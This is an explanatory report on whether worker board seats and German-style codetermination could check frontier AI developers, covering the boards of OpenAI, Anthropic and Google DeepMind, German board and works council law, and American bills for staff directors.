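# Worker Board Representation and Codetermination as a Check on AI Developers

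## What is codetermination, and who governs AI developers today?

Codetermination is employees' legal right to help govern the company they work for, through elected board members, works councils or both. Germany has the best-known system, in which employees of the largest companies elect half of the board that oversees the executives. Employees have no such right under American company law.

Some writers want to bring codetermination to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They reason that the people who build a dangerous system will often see the danger first and could hold the system back if they had a formal vote. One worry is that many of those people also own shares in the company, so a delay costs them money.

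### Four kinds of staff power

Employees can hold formal power over a company in several ways, and the effect of a proposal depends largely on which one it uses. The most familiar is a seat on the board. A staff director is a board member whom employees elect or nominate and who has the same vote as every other director on all board decisions. An executive who sits on the board is not a staff director, because the staff did not choose her. A staff director's influence depends on the size of the board and how the other directors split. One staff director on a board of seven can ask for documents, argue and put a dissent on record, but wins a vote only if at least three other directors agree.

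A works council is a body that employees elect at their workplace, separate from the company's board. It has legal rights to information and consultation, and on some matters the employer cannot act without its consent. Those matters mostly concern working conditions, such as hours, monitoring and dismissals, so a works council would not ordinarily have a say over whether to release an AI model.

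Employees could also vote on particular decisions. Company rules can make certain decisions reserved matters, meaning the company may not make them without the consent of a named body or class of directors. If that body were the workforce, or a committee it elected, employees would have no say over ordinary business but could block, for example, the release of a model that had failed a safety test. This power would be narrower than a board seat but much stronger over the decisions it covered.

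Many AI staff also hold equity, meaning shares, options or similar rights whose value to them depends on the company's value. Where the shares carry votes, staff vote as shareholders, which is not codetermination as defined above. Each person's voting power depends on how many shares they hold, so an early engineer can outvote a hundred recent recruits, and someone who resigns but keeps the shares keeps the votes.

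### What a board does, and for whom

A board of directors sits between a company's owners and the managers who run it. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest commitments, and should notice when something is going badly wrong. It leaves daily management to the executives. In a typical American corporation, shareholders elect the directors, who oversee the company to maximise its value for those shareholders, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. Shareholders who think the directors are failing them can vote them out or sue.

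Directors' two main legal duties are the duty of care, to inform themselves properly before deciding, and the duty of loyalty, to put the company's interests ahead of their own. Under the "business judgment rule", American courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest, even if it turns out badly. A staff director would owe the same duties as the rest of the board. Even if employees elected her, she would owe her loyalty to the company and could not simply vote as they instructed.

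OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The law of Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, also requires these directors to consider the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Those people have no right to sue if directors neglect their interests. Shareholders do, but courts defer heavily to the balance that directors strike. *Amoral Drift* records scholars' doubts that such a law can hold directors to account if they decide to sacrifice everyone else's interests. In practice, the law mostly allows directors to give up profit for safety without requiring them to, and they face little risk of a lawsuit either way, so it matters a great deal who picks them.

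### Who elects the boards in late 2026

The nonprofit above OpenAI, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the nonprofit kept this power when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also veto safety-related decisions. Because a nonprofit has no shareholders, no outside electorate chooses the Foundation's own directors, nearly all of whom also sit on the company's board. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whom Gioino interviewed, argues that they are hardly more constrained than the directors who ran OpenAI before the change.

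Employees elect nobody in this arrangement. OpenAI was still a private company in November 2026, so a stock-market listing had not changed the arrangement. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) put a possible OpenAI listing at "as early as next year". Fried told Gioino that he would not be surprised if OpenAI returned to the state attorneys general, who had agreed to the 2025 terms, to ask for changes if the structure deterred investors.

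Anthropic's stock market listing changed who votes on what. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes each of the board's seven seats before the listing. Holders of common stock elected two directors, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei. Holders of voting preferred stock, the kind that outside investors usually own, elected one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, had the right to elect the other four, though one of those seats was vacant. Founders and employees typically own a start-up's common stock, so some of Anthropic's staff probably helped elect two directors as shareholders.

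Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November 2026 that it had closed its public offering, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed publicly in October, divides the stock into five classes.

| Class | Main holders | What the holders vote on | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, co-founders, employees | General shareholder matters, one vote per share | Yes |
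| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | None |
| F (a single share) | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the votes | None |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of the directors | None |

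Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, counts four of the seven board seats for the Trust and three for the founders. The trustees take no part in daily management. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they also cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves and must act through the directors they choose. Those directors do not control all of the board's work. Because the Trust elects the majority, Nasdaq's rules class Anthropic as a "controlled company" and do not require it to have an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

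The founders' single share decides the remaining board seats. A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast it. If most of them cannot agree, the share follows the split among Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, staff who own Class A shares can vote for directors but cannot outvote the founders. The November listing removed whatever weight their ordinary shares had in board elections, except when the founders deadlock.

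Anthropic issues Class E shares to people because they work there, which makes the shares the closest thing to a formal vote for employees as employees at any of the three companies. The shares pay nothing, and they do not fill a board seat, since the Trust and the founders together can elect every director. Accounts of what the shares do cover are imprecise. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), an unsigned newsletter article, refers to "specified protections". Mowshowitz (2026) is more specific in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a long commentary on the filing, where he concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

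That is one commentator's interpretation, but the idea of an override is not new. In June, before the listing, Gioino described a rule under which a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Fried approved of the rule, reasoning that trustees who can lose their positions will not go too far. If Mowshowitz is right, the staff now hold some of that power, though they could use it only together with the founders. They could use it to restrain trustees who had grown careless about safety, or to remove trustees whose decisions cost the company too much money.

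Google DeepMind, the simplest case, is part of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, has had publicly traded shares since Google's listing in 2004, so the listings of 2026 did not change how it is governed. Alphabet's shareholders elect its directors. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Alphabet pays its staff largely in non-voting shares, and no class of its stock gives employees a vote as employees.

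### What a check would have to do

People who want a check on AI developers mostly worry about external harm, which is harm a company's decisions cause to people who are neither its owners nor its employees. For example, an AI developer's model might help criminals break into a hospital's computers. The company earns revenue from the model while the hospital's patients suffer the harm, so directors who answer only to shareholders have little financial reason to consider that harm.

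Employees are an odd choice to guard against external harm, because by definition they are not the people who suffer it, and their pay depends on the company that causes it. Giving them votes would protect outsiders only if the employees, or the directors they elect, can recognize harmful decisions, are willing to oppose them, and have the power to block them.

Employees' willingness to act as a check is the hardest condition to take for granted. *Amoral Drift* uses the word "superstakeholders" for people such as staff and business partners who hold a large stake in a start-up's future profits, and argues that they have pushed OpenAI and Anthropic towards profit, as everyone feared shareholders would. If that is correct, moving votes from investors to employees would only give them to another group with money at stake. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, whose theory *Amoral Drift*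 builds on, think that shareholders also care about social damage, but only so far as they feel responsible for it. A small shareholder facing a takeover bid from a dirtier company knows that one vote will not change the result, and so takes the money. The same reasoning suggests that the form of staff power could matter, because a staff director with one vote in seven has more reason to feel responsible than an employee with one vote in several thousand.

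The case for putting staff on the board looks strongest when it rests on their knowledge. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and KSL names its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both are outsiders to AI research and presumably learn about a model mainly from what management shows them. A researcher who had run the tests would know more from the start. But employees' knowledge varies widely in a large company, and a staff director from the sales team might know no more about a model's dangers than Narasimhan does.

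Formal powers can fail the first time someone uses them. Fried and Idan Reiter cite Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee a permanent right to sell in Israel.

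AI staff can also have power without a formal vote, at least when nearly all of them want the same thing. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees had no formal vote, but their threat to leave for Microsoft forced the board to take back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just fired. Codetermination would give staff a routine way to use that power on decisions too small or too divisive for a mass walkout. None of the three companies has a staff director, so evidence on how such directors behave has to come from other industries, mostly from Germany.

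## How does codetermination work in Germany?

Large German companies have two boards. A management board runs the business, and a supervisory board appoints, monitors and can dismiss its members. Employee representatives sit on the supervisory board. Works councils are separate bodies with their own statute, so an employee of a large manufacturer typically votes in elections for both the works council and the supervisory board.

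### Three sets of rules for the board

The oldest codetermination rules still in force cover coal and steel. *Codetermination and power in the workplace*, a study from the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, traces them to a statute that the Allies imposed in 1948. Leaders of German heavy industry had helped to fund the Nazis and had supplied the weapons for both world wars. To prevent a repeat, the Allies gave workers half the board seats in large iron, coal and steel companies, and took other steps to disperse the industrialists' power. Preventing harm to people outside the companies was therefore part of the case for equal representation from the start.

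West Germany's parliament made parity in these industries national law in 1951. The *Mitbestimmungsgesetz* (1951), as reproduced by German History in Documents and Images, sets the board at eleven members: four representatives and one further member for each side, plus an eleventh. According to *How co-determination works on the supervisory board*, a guide from the metalworkers' union IG Metall, the eleventh member must be neutral and chairs the board. The neutral member breaks any five-to-five tie, so neither side is assured of winning.

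The law applies to coal and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees. The government's draft would also have covered smaller companies with more than a million marks of capital, according to *Das parlamentarische Werden des Mitbestimmungs-Gesetzes* (Schöne, 1951), a member of parliament's account of how the bill passed. Pahl (1951) notes in *Zusammenfassung wichtiger Aspekte des Gesetzes zur Mitbestimmung in der Montanindustrie* that the body that formally elected the staff directors had to accept the unions' nominees. A majority of the employees' representatives also had to agree to the appointment of the labour director, the executive in charge of personnel.

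Unions wanted these rules for the whole economy, but a 1952 law gave employees in other industries a third of the seats. The unions saw this as a defeat, according to EPI. In 1976, a government led by the Social Democrats raised the share to half in companies with more than 2,000 employees. In return, the Social Democrats' business-friendly coalition partner, the Free Democrats, obtained a tie-break in the shareholders' favour.

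| Rules | Companies covered | Employees' share of the board | Who settles a tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coal and steel (1951) | More than 1,000 employees | 5 of 11 | The neutral member |
| Parity codetermination (1976) | More than 2,000 employees | 6 of 12, 8 of 16 or 10 of 20 | The chair, normally from the shareholders' side |
| One-third codetermination (1952, re-enacted in 2004) | More than 500 and up to 2,000 employees | One third | The shareholders' directors have a majority anyway |

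### Who votes and who can stand

The 1976 Act (juris, *Gesetz über die Mitbestimmung der Arbeitnehmer*, 1976) sets the size of a parity board by the size of the workforce. Companies with up to 10,000 employees have twelve directors, those with up to 20,000 have sixteen, and larger ones have twenty. On a board of twenty, the ten staff directors must include seven company employees and three union representatives. The smaller boards have two union representatives each.

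One of the seven employees must be a senior manager. Senior managers nominate the candidates for that seat, but the whole electorate chooses between them. A manager whose career depends on the executives may be more willing than a union official to side with them, so the ten staff directors may not vote together.

Employees aged 18 or over can vote, as can agency workers whose assignment lasts more than three months. Candidates for the employee seats need a year's service. In companies with up to 8,000 employees, staff vote directly for the directors. In larger companies, they elect one delegate for every 90 voters, and the delegates choose the directors. Staff in either group can vote to switch to the other method if at least half of them take part. Wissmann, in a commentary for a German legal policy congress, complains that the procedure remains forbiddingly complicated even after reforms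 between 2002 and 2005.

Voters have little chance of removing a staff director early. For an ordinary employee's seat, three-quarters of the eligible employees must first petition for her removal, and then three-quarters of the votes cast must favor it. A staff director who opposed a decision that was profitable and popular with her colleagues would probably keep her seat until the next election.

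### A tied vote, step by step

Suppose an AI developer needed its board's consent to release a new model. The board has ten staff directors, who all think the model is unsafe, and ten shareholders' directors, who all want to release it.

The first vote is ten against ten. A resolution needs a majority of the votes cast, so the proposal fails. The board then votes again on the same question. If that vote also ties, the chair gets a second vote, and the release passes eleven to ten. The deputy chair never gets a second vote, even when standing in for the chair.

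A tied proposal fails, so the staff directors would have a veto if the Act stopped at the first ballot. The casting vote removes that veto. Even without the casting vote, the shareholders' directors could block any proposal from the staff side by forcing a tie.

The chair normally comes from the shareholders' side because of how the board elects one. A candidate needs votes from two-thirds of all members, or 14 on a board of 20. If the board cannot reach that majority for both the chair and the deputy, the shareholders' directors choose the chair and the staff directors choose the deputy.

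A single director who breaks ranks can still change the result. If one of the shareholders' directors votes with the staff, the release fails by eleven to nine and the chair has no tie to break. If that director abstains instead, it still fails, by ten to nine. But if the senior manager among the staff directors supports the release, it passes by eleven to nine on the first ballot. To block a release, the staff directors therefore have to stay united and find one ally, whereas a lone staff director on a board of seven needs three allies.

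Worker representatives who oppose a decision together may also have some effect when they lose the vote. A chair who needs the workforce's cooperation on next year's job cuts might prefer a compromise to overruling all of them. However, EPI's review of interviews and surveys finds that worker representatives often defer to the shareholders' side because employees benefit when the company performs well.

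### Appointing and dismissing executives

The rules for choosing executives give the staff side more time and slightly more bargaining power. A candidate needs two-thirds of the members' votes in the first ballot (14 out of 20), so the shareholders' directors must win over at least four staff directors or try again.

If the candidate falls short, a committee of the chair, the deputy chair and one director from each side has a month to make a proposal. In the second ballot, a candidate needs a majority of all the members, which is eleven votes, so abstentions count against the candidate, unlike in an ordinary vote. If that ballot also fails, the chair has two votes in the third. The threshold is still eleven, so if all ten staff directors oppose a candidate, every shareholder director must vote in favor for the candidate to win.

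Dismissals follow the same steps. If the shareholder directors are united, they can remove a chief executive whom all the staff directors want to keep, though they may have to wait some weeks. Staff directors could dismiss a reckless chief executive in the second ballot if all ten of them and one shareholder director voted for it.

The 1976 Act, in juris' text, requires the company to have a labour director but, unlike the coal and steel rule, gives the staff side no veto over the choice. On a few questions, staff directors' votes do not count. If the company owns at least a quarter of another company under the same Act, a majority of the shareholders' directors alone decides how to use its rights in that company on matters such as appointing managers or dissolving the business.

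### Transactions that need the board's consent

According to IG Metall's guide, a supervisory board may not intervene directly in daily management. Its main power over particular decisions comes from the Stock Corporation Act, which requires the company's articles or the board itself to list types of transaction that executives cannot carry out without the board's consent. These reserved matters typically include large acquisitions, investments and loans, and plant closures.

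The list of transactions that need the board's approval could probably include the release of a powerful AI model, as long as the board defined the category clearly and confined it to important cases. But adding an item takes an ordinary majority, so the staff directors would need votes from the shareholders' directors. If the board refuses a transaction, the executives can ask the shareholders' meeting to approve it, and a three-quarters majority of the votes cast there overrides the board.

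Volkswagen is an exception. A separate statute, which the 1976 Act leaves in force, requires two-thirds of the company's supervisory board to approve building or moving a plant, so the staff directors can block such a plan.

### What works councils can block

Works councils need far fewer employees. The *Works Constitution Act* (2001), in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation, sets the minimum at five permanent employees with a vote, three of whom must be eligible to stand for election. Three employees or a union can call the meeting that starts the process of forming a council, which is not automatic. Employees aged 16 or over vote, normally every four years, and candidates must be at least 18 with six months' service.

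Executive staff have no part in the works council. The Act's definition of executive staff includes people whose work is important to the company's development, requires special knowledge, and involves making major decisions or substantially influencing them. A researcher who largely decides whether a model has passed its safety tests might fall under that definition. In doubtful cases, a high salary can count towards executive status, which would exclude more people at an AI developer than at most other employers. Some of the staff who know most about a model's dangers could therefore lose their vote for the works council, although they would keep their vote for the supervisory board.

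On some subjects, as Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*, a guide for employers, explains, the employer can act only with the council's agreement. They include:

- the start and end of the working day, and temporary overtime;
- principles of pay, bonus rates and leave;
- devices that monitor employees' behaviour or performance;
- health protection at work, within the limits of existing safety law;
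- staff questionnaires and guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss.

If the employer and works council cannot agree on these matters, a conciliation committee decides. Each side appoints the same number of members, and they agree on an independent chair or ask a labour court to appoint one. The chair votes only if the others tie. The council therefore cannot block a measure forever, but it can force the decision to a committee that the employer does not control. This gives it a stronger position on these matters than employee representatives have on a parity board, where the shareholders' chair breaks ties.

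In companies with more than twenty voting employees, the works council must consent to each recruitment or transfer, but it can refuse only on grounds set by the Works Constitution Act, and a labour court can overrule it. The employer must also consult the council before dismissing an employee, or the dismissal is void. The employer can go ahead even if the council objects, but if the council objected in time and on one of the Act's grounds, an employee who sues can usually insist on keeping her job until the court decides.

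The works council has weaker rights over the company's business plans. A company with more than 100 permanent employees must have a finance committee, which the council appoints. The employer must tell the committee about the company's finances, production and investment plans, and any change in the organisation's aims, but may withhold documents that would put trade secrets at risk. The employer must also consult the council about major changes, such as a closure or an entirely new way of working, if they could seriously disadvantage staff. The council can obtain compensation for those employees through the conciliation committee, but it cannot use that committee to stop the change.

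### New technology and AI at work

The codetermination right over monitoring devices covers most workplace software, because German courts apply it to any system capable of tracking what employees do, even if the employer doesn't intend to monitor them. It would cover an AI assistant that logs each person's prompts and a tool that rates programmers by their output.

In 2021 parliament amended three parts of the Works Constitution Act to mention AI, according to JD Supra's *AI Watch*. Employers must now inform the works council about plans to use AI in working procedures. The council's right to approve selection guidelines continues to apply when AI helps to write them. When the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, the Act treats outside expert advice as necessary, so the employer cannot argue that the council does not need it. The council and the employer still have to agree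 on terms with the expert.

Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's note for companies in Germany, warns that AI projects can trigger the full range of these rights and delay deployment. But in January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused a works council's request to stop employees from using ChatGPT. The employees used it in a web browser through their own accounts, so the employer could not see what they did with it, and the monitoring right did not apply.

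Some rights cover only how an employer does something. Luther's *The implications of mobile working and artificial intelligence for works constitution law*, another law firm's guide, gives the example of remote work. The council has a say in the hours, the equipment and data protection, but it cannot decide whether the employer offers remote work.

### Why these rights do not cover product safety

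If an AI developer used a system to score its own employees in Germany and recommend whom to dismiss, its works council could demand changes and take the dispute to the conciliation committee. If the developer only sold the system to other companies, its works council would have no say over the effects on those companies' employees. Those employees might have a say through their own works council, but only if they worked in Germany and their company had one.

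The environmental provisions of the Works Constitution Act come closest to protecting outsiders. The works council has a duty to promote environmental protection, but the Act defines this in terms of the workplace's buildings, equipment, working methods and processes. That would cover a factory's emissions but not the damage a customer does with an AI model after its release.

Staff might try to use a right over working conditions for another purpose. For example, a works council worried about an unsafe model could refuse the overtime needed to finish it on schedule. This might delay the model. But the conciliation committee would have to weigh the interests of the establishment and its employees, and the Act does not require it to consider the interests of people outside. The council also cannot call a strike or interfere unilaterally with management.

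Health protection fits more naturally. Employees who test models by reading violent or abusive material could obtain daily time limits on this work through their council. The limits would protect the testers, but the company could still release the model.

Staff directors on supervisory boards vote on every question before the board, including product safety where it arises. IG Metall says the first rule for its members on these boards is commitment to employees' well-being, with securing and creating jobs as the top priority. That rule could lead them to support or oppose a dangerous product that kept a thousand people in work.

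IG Metall limits how much its members can keep from board pay. An ordinary staff director who receives more than €5,000 a year for board work must give 90% of the excess to a union-affiliated foundation. This weakens one personal reason to please the company, though her job and the value of any shares she owns still depend on the company.

### Secrecy and protection from dismissal

Works council members may not reveal trade or business secrets that they learn through their office and that the employer has expressly declared confidential. This duty continues after they leave the council, but they may discuss the secrets with each other and with the employee representatives on the supervisory board. Under the Works Constitution Act, a breach can be punished by up to a year in prison, or up to two years if the person acted for money or to cause harm.

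Information moves less freely from the board to employees. Staff directors have the same duties as other members, according to *German Stock Corporation Law*, an overview by the law firm Rose & Partner. Under the Stock Corporation Act, those duties include keeping confidential reports and discussions secret. A staff director who learned at a board meeting that a model had failed a safety test could raise it there and vote accordingly, but she generally could not warn the employees who elected her.

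The Whistleblower Protection Act of 2023 overrides secrecy duties in some cases. It protects people who report certain breaches of law to a designated office or authority, but permits public disclosure only in narrow circumstances. The Act usually would not cover reports about a dangerous but lawful AI release, which is the kind of decision AI staff would most need to speak about.

Protection from dismissal is also uneven. An employer can normally dismiss a works council member only for a compelling reason, such as serious misconduct, and only with the council's consent. If the council refuses, the employer can ask a labour court to give consent instead. Otherwise, the Protection against Dismissal Act prohibits dismissal during the member's term and for a year afterwards, unless the workplace closes.

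Staff directors have less protection unless they also sit on a works council, as many do. The 1976 Act forbids a company to obstruct them or to damage their careers because of their board work, but no one has to approve their dismissal. If a company gave another reason for dismissing a staff director, she would have to contest it in court. An employee who loses her job also loses her board seat, because she no longer qualifies for it. Union representatives are safer because the company does not employ them.

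### How companies avoid the rules

The best-known route is the European company, or SE (*Societas Europaea*), a legal form under EU law. The 1976 Act does not apply to SEs. Instead, the management of a future SE negotiates staff representation with a body representing the employees. If the talks fail, fallback rules largely preserve the share of board seats that employees had before the change.

Growth alone does not require an SE to renegotiate employee representation on its board. A company that becomes an SE with 1,900 employees can keep one-third codetermination after it reaches 20,000, and one that converts with 450 can still have no employee representatives on its board as it grows. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an SE founded without employees, and therefore without negotiations, did not have to hold them later merely because it had acquired subsidiaries with staff.

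Companies also choose the SE form for other reasons. Allianz, BASF and SAP are all SEs, and employees fill half the seats on each of their supervisory boards. An SE can replace the two boards with a single one, but most German SEs have kept both (Redenius-Hövermann, Strenger and Bernhardt, *Corporate Governance in Germany*, 2025).

Splitting a workforce among subsidiaries can also keep a group below the threshold for one-third codetermination. The 1976 Act counts employees of every company the parent controls, but the one-third law counts a subsidiary's staff only if there is a formal control agreement or a comparable legal tie. A parent with four subsidiaries of 400 employees each may therefore have no staff directors. Wissmann considers this distinction outdated because it makes no difference to a subsidiary's employees whether the parent controls it by contract or by owning most of the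 shares. He also finds it contradictory that employees who don't count toward the threshold can still vote if the parent holds a board election.

### Do any AI developers meet the thresholds?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet are American corporations, so German law gives their employees no board seats. The 1976 Act applies to a list of German legal forms and counts only employees in Germany. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice accepted the exclusion of staff abroad, in a shareholder's case against the travel company TUI. Even if one of the AI companies moved its headquarters to Munich, its researchers in San Francisco could not vote for employee representatives on its board.

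A German subsidiary could qualify for codetermination on its own. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced Munich offices in 2025, and neither is likely to have reached 500 employees in Germany. Google has been in the country much longer, with staff in sales, cloud computing and engineering, and is the most likely of the three to have a subsidiary above a threshold. If a foreign parent controls several German companies through one of them, the 1976 Act can treat that company as the head of the German group and count all the group's employees together.

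An AI developer might also argue that it is exempt as a scientific organisation. The 1976 Act does not apply to companies that directly and predominantly serve scientific purposes, and the Works Constitution Act has a partial exemption on similar terms. A business that earns billions from subscriptions would struggle to make this argument, but a small research subsidiary with no customers might have a better chance.

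Staff directors at a German subsidiary would oversee the subsidiary's managers, who do not decide when the parent company releases a model. A works council is more realistic, because the Munich offices need only five permanent employees to elect one. It would have rights over those employees' working hours and the software that monitors them, but not over the models their colleagues build in California.

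## Who wants staff on the boards of AI developers, and why?

German law does not apply to the boards of American AI developers, so anyone who wants staff directors there must persuade the companies or change American law. In *Researchers United?*, a January 2025 Brookings commentary, a venture capitalist who invests in AI urges staff to organise and use the bargaining power they already have. They could press executives to let them elect one board representative, and set up works councils to advise management. These councils would have none of the consent rights of a German works council, but staff could still use them to insist that the company consult the people a model affects, or adopt particular technical safeguards.

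The investor suggests that a board might discuss firing its chief executive differently with an elected employee in the room. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety concerns (Fortune, 2026). A staff director would probably have warned the others that the workforce would side with Altman. The warning might have spared the company a crisis, but it would have made the directors less likely to act on their concerns.

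The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* addresses the companies themselves. Nathan Schneider, Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein recommend worker-run committees with more say over decisions that managers usually make alone. They think the unusual structures of OpenAI and Anthropic leave room for such committees, but do not say which decisions the committees would cover or whether the committees could block a decision. They want as many kinds of worker as possible to take part, from elite engineers to testers and support staff. They also praise German codetermination and mention Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotech company whose employees hold shares with extra votes. The people behind the two proposals are connected, since the investor thanks Siddarth in the Brookings acknowledgements.

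The International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, which the Spanish government set up, wants much stronger rights for workers in companies generally, not just AI developers. Its paper, *Towards a Right to Shape AI*, proposes that employees elect a third of the board in firms with 50 to 1,000 employees and half in larger ones. For the larger firms, it cites Germany's coal and steel rules, which give the shareholders' side no casting vote. The committee argues that companies developing or using AI need their workers' ethical views and practical knowledge, and that workers should be able to change what the company makes.

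The committee would also require large companies to identify everyone who works for them through contractors, so that these workers could be represented too. At an AI developer, that could include people in poorer countries who label training data. They presumably own no shares in the developer, so they would lose less from a delay than its engineers would. But the committee is advising Spain and the EU, and its rules would not bind a board in San Francisco.

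### American bills that would cover AI developers

Three American plans would require staff directors at large companies in every industry, which would include AI developers.

| Plan | Companies covered | Staff's share of the board | Staff directors on a board of seven | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward Work Act | Companies with listed shares | At least one third | 3 | Introduced in the House in April 2026 and sent to committee |
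| Accountable Capitalism Act | More than $1 billion in annual revenue | At least 40% | 3 | Introduced in the Senate in December 2024; lapsed when that Congress ended |
| Sanders's plan | Listed companies, and others with at least $100 million in assets or revenue | At least 45% | 4 | Campaign plan for the 2020 election; his staff repeated the 45% in October 2025 |

Senator Tammy Baldwin, a Democrat, wrote the original Reward Work Act in 2018. A summary from her office presents it mainly as a way to stop companies from buying back their own shares on the stock market. Representative Jesús García sponsors the *Reward Work Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) now before the House. Each employee would have one vote, according to PolicyRisk's *Reward Work Act*, and companies would have two years to comply. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

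Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Accountable Capitalism Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024) would require the largest companies to obtain a federal charter. Their directors would then have to consider employees, customers and others as well as shareholders, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2024). Common Dreams reports that a company would also need approval from 75% of its directors and 75% of its shareholders to spend money on politics. If staff directors held 40% of the seats at an AI developer and voted together, they could therefore block its political spending, such as funding for a campaign against safety laws.

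*Taming the corporate Leviathan* (Dammann and Eidenmueller, 2020) sets out the thresholds in Senator Bernie Sanders's plan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet all exceed them, as well as those in Warren's. The Reward Work Act applies only to listed companies, so it would cover Alphabet and Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, but not OpenAI while it remains private. Google DeepMind's researchers would vote alongside all of Alphabet's other employees and might not elect anyone from their own laboratory.

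On a small board, rounding can change who has the majority. Anthropic has seven directors, so a 45% minimum would be 3.15 seats, which must be rounded up to four, and the staff would control the board. To keep staff directors in the minority, the company would need at least eleven seats, five of them for staff.

Unless the boards grew, staff directors would also replace existing ones. On Anthropic's board of seven, three staff directors would replace either all three of the founders' choices or at least one of the Long-Term Benefit Trust's four, and a fourth would end the Trust's majority. At OpenAI, each staff director would replace someone the nonprofit Foundation appointed. Laws meant to limit shareholders' power would therefore take seats from bodies that are supposed to put the companies' missions ahead of profit.

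Sanders has linked worker board seats to AI, though his concern is how employers use it. In *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), his minority staff on the Senate HELP Committee warn that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. They got that figure by asking ChatGPT to assess job descriptions, and they acknowledge the method's limits. They want workers to elect at least 45% of directors so that workers can influence how their companies use AI. A director elected by Walmart's workers, for example, could oppose a plan to automate its warehouses.

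The same plan would require large companies to transfer at least 20% of their stock to workers over ten years. That would spread the gains from automation more widely, but at an AI developer it would also give staff directors and the workers who elect them a larger financial interest in the company's growth.

### The case for staff directors

Part of the Brookings commentary's argument is that people who build a model have a better idea of which fixes would help or backfire, and can act faster than a legislature. Even fairly new employees influence how a company tests a model. The Collective Intelligence Project agrees that AI workers have a unique perspective, but cautions that they do not always have the information they need for company decisions. A researcher may understand a model's failures but know nothing about the company's contracts or cash reserves. A board seat would give her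 access to that information, which is a reason to prefer a seat to an outside advisory role.

The investor also argues that AI developers cannot easily replace their best researchers. An AI technologist once told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. The number has since grown, but the investor reports that leading researchers still earn $5 million or more a year. Executives might well concede a board seat to people whose departure could ruin the company.

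The shortage of AI researchers explains why a company might agree to staff representation, but it is at least as good a reason for regular consultation with senior researchers as for a company-wide election. Researchers already have influence because they can threaten to leave. An election with one vote per employee would give most of the votes to people who are easier to replace, including sales and office staff.

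Researchers may also become easier to replace. The Senate HELP Committee minority staff say software engineers are now creating their own replacements. If AI takes over much of the research at AI developers, threatening to resign will become less effective, but a legal right to elect directors would remain. This gives staff a reason to seek formal rights while they can still bargain for them. It is a weaker reason for the public to support those rights, because fewer people would hold the votes as the workforce shrank.

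The investor also thinks staff have different values from management. In the investor's view, staff hear more criticism, have less pride invested in past decisions and have less reason to maximise the share price above all else. They may therefore be more willing to make sacrifices to reduce AI's risks. The investor points out that staff have opposed military contracts and called for whistleblower protection. Employees at several AI developers agreed with the general argument in conversation, but they had an obvious reason to, since it portrays them favourably. The investor concedes that the line between worker and owner is blurred at these companies.

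Dammann and Eidenmueller worry that very large companies will use their wealth to undermine democratic institutions, and they mention AI as a technology that adds to corporate power. They argue that splitting the votes between shareholders and employees would make it harder for either group to misuse the company's resources alone. They avoid the question of whose values are better by comparing codetermination to the separation of powers in a constitution, since people can support checks on a president without thinking that members of Congress are more virtuous.

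This argument requires less of employees, but they still need to disagree with shareholders some of the time. A second chamber of parliament is a poor check if its members want the same things as members of the first. Employees who hold large equity stakes may agree with shareholders on the decisions that matter most to outsiders.

### Doubts about staff as a check

The Collective Intelligence Project warns that the public cannot necessarily rely on employees to act in its interest, particularly when a relatively small number of elite employees stand to make a lot of money. Time reported that after OpenAI's board fired Altman, staff with valuable equity joined investors in pressuring the board. Giving each employee one vote would limit the influence of the richest few, but it would help less if most of their colleagues also owned enough shares to care about the share price.

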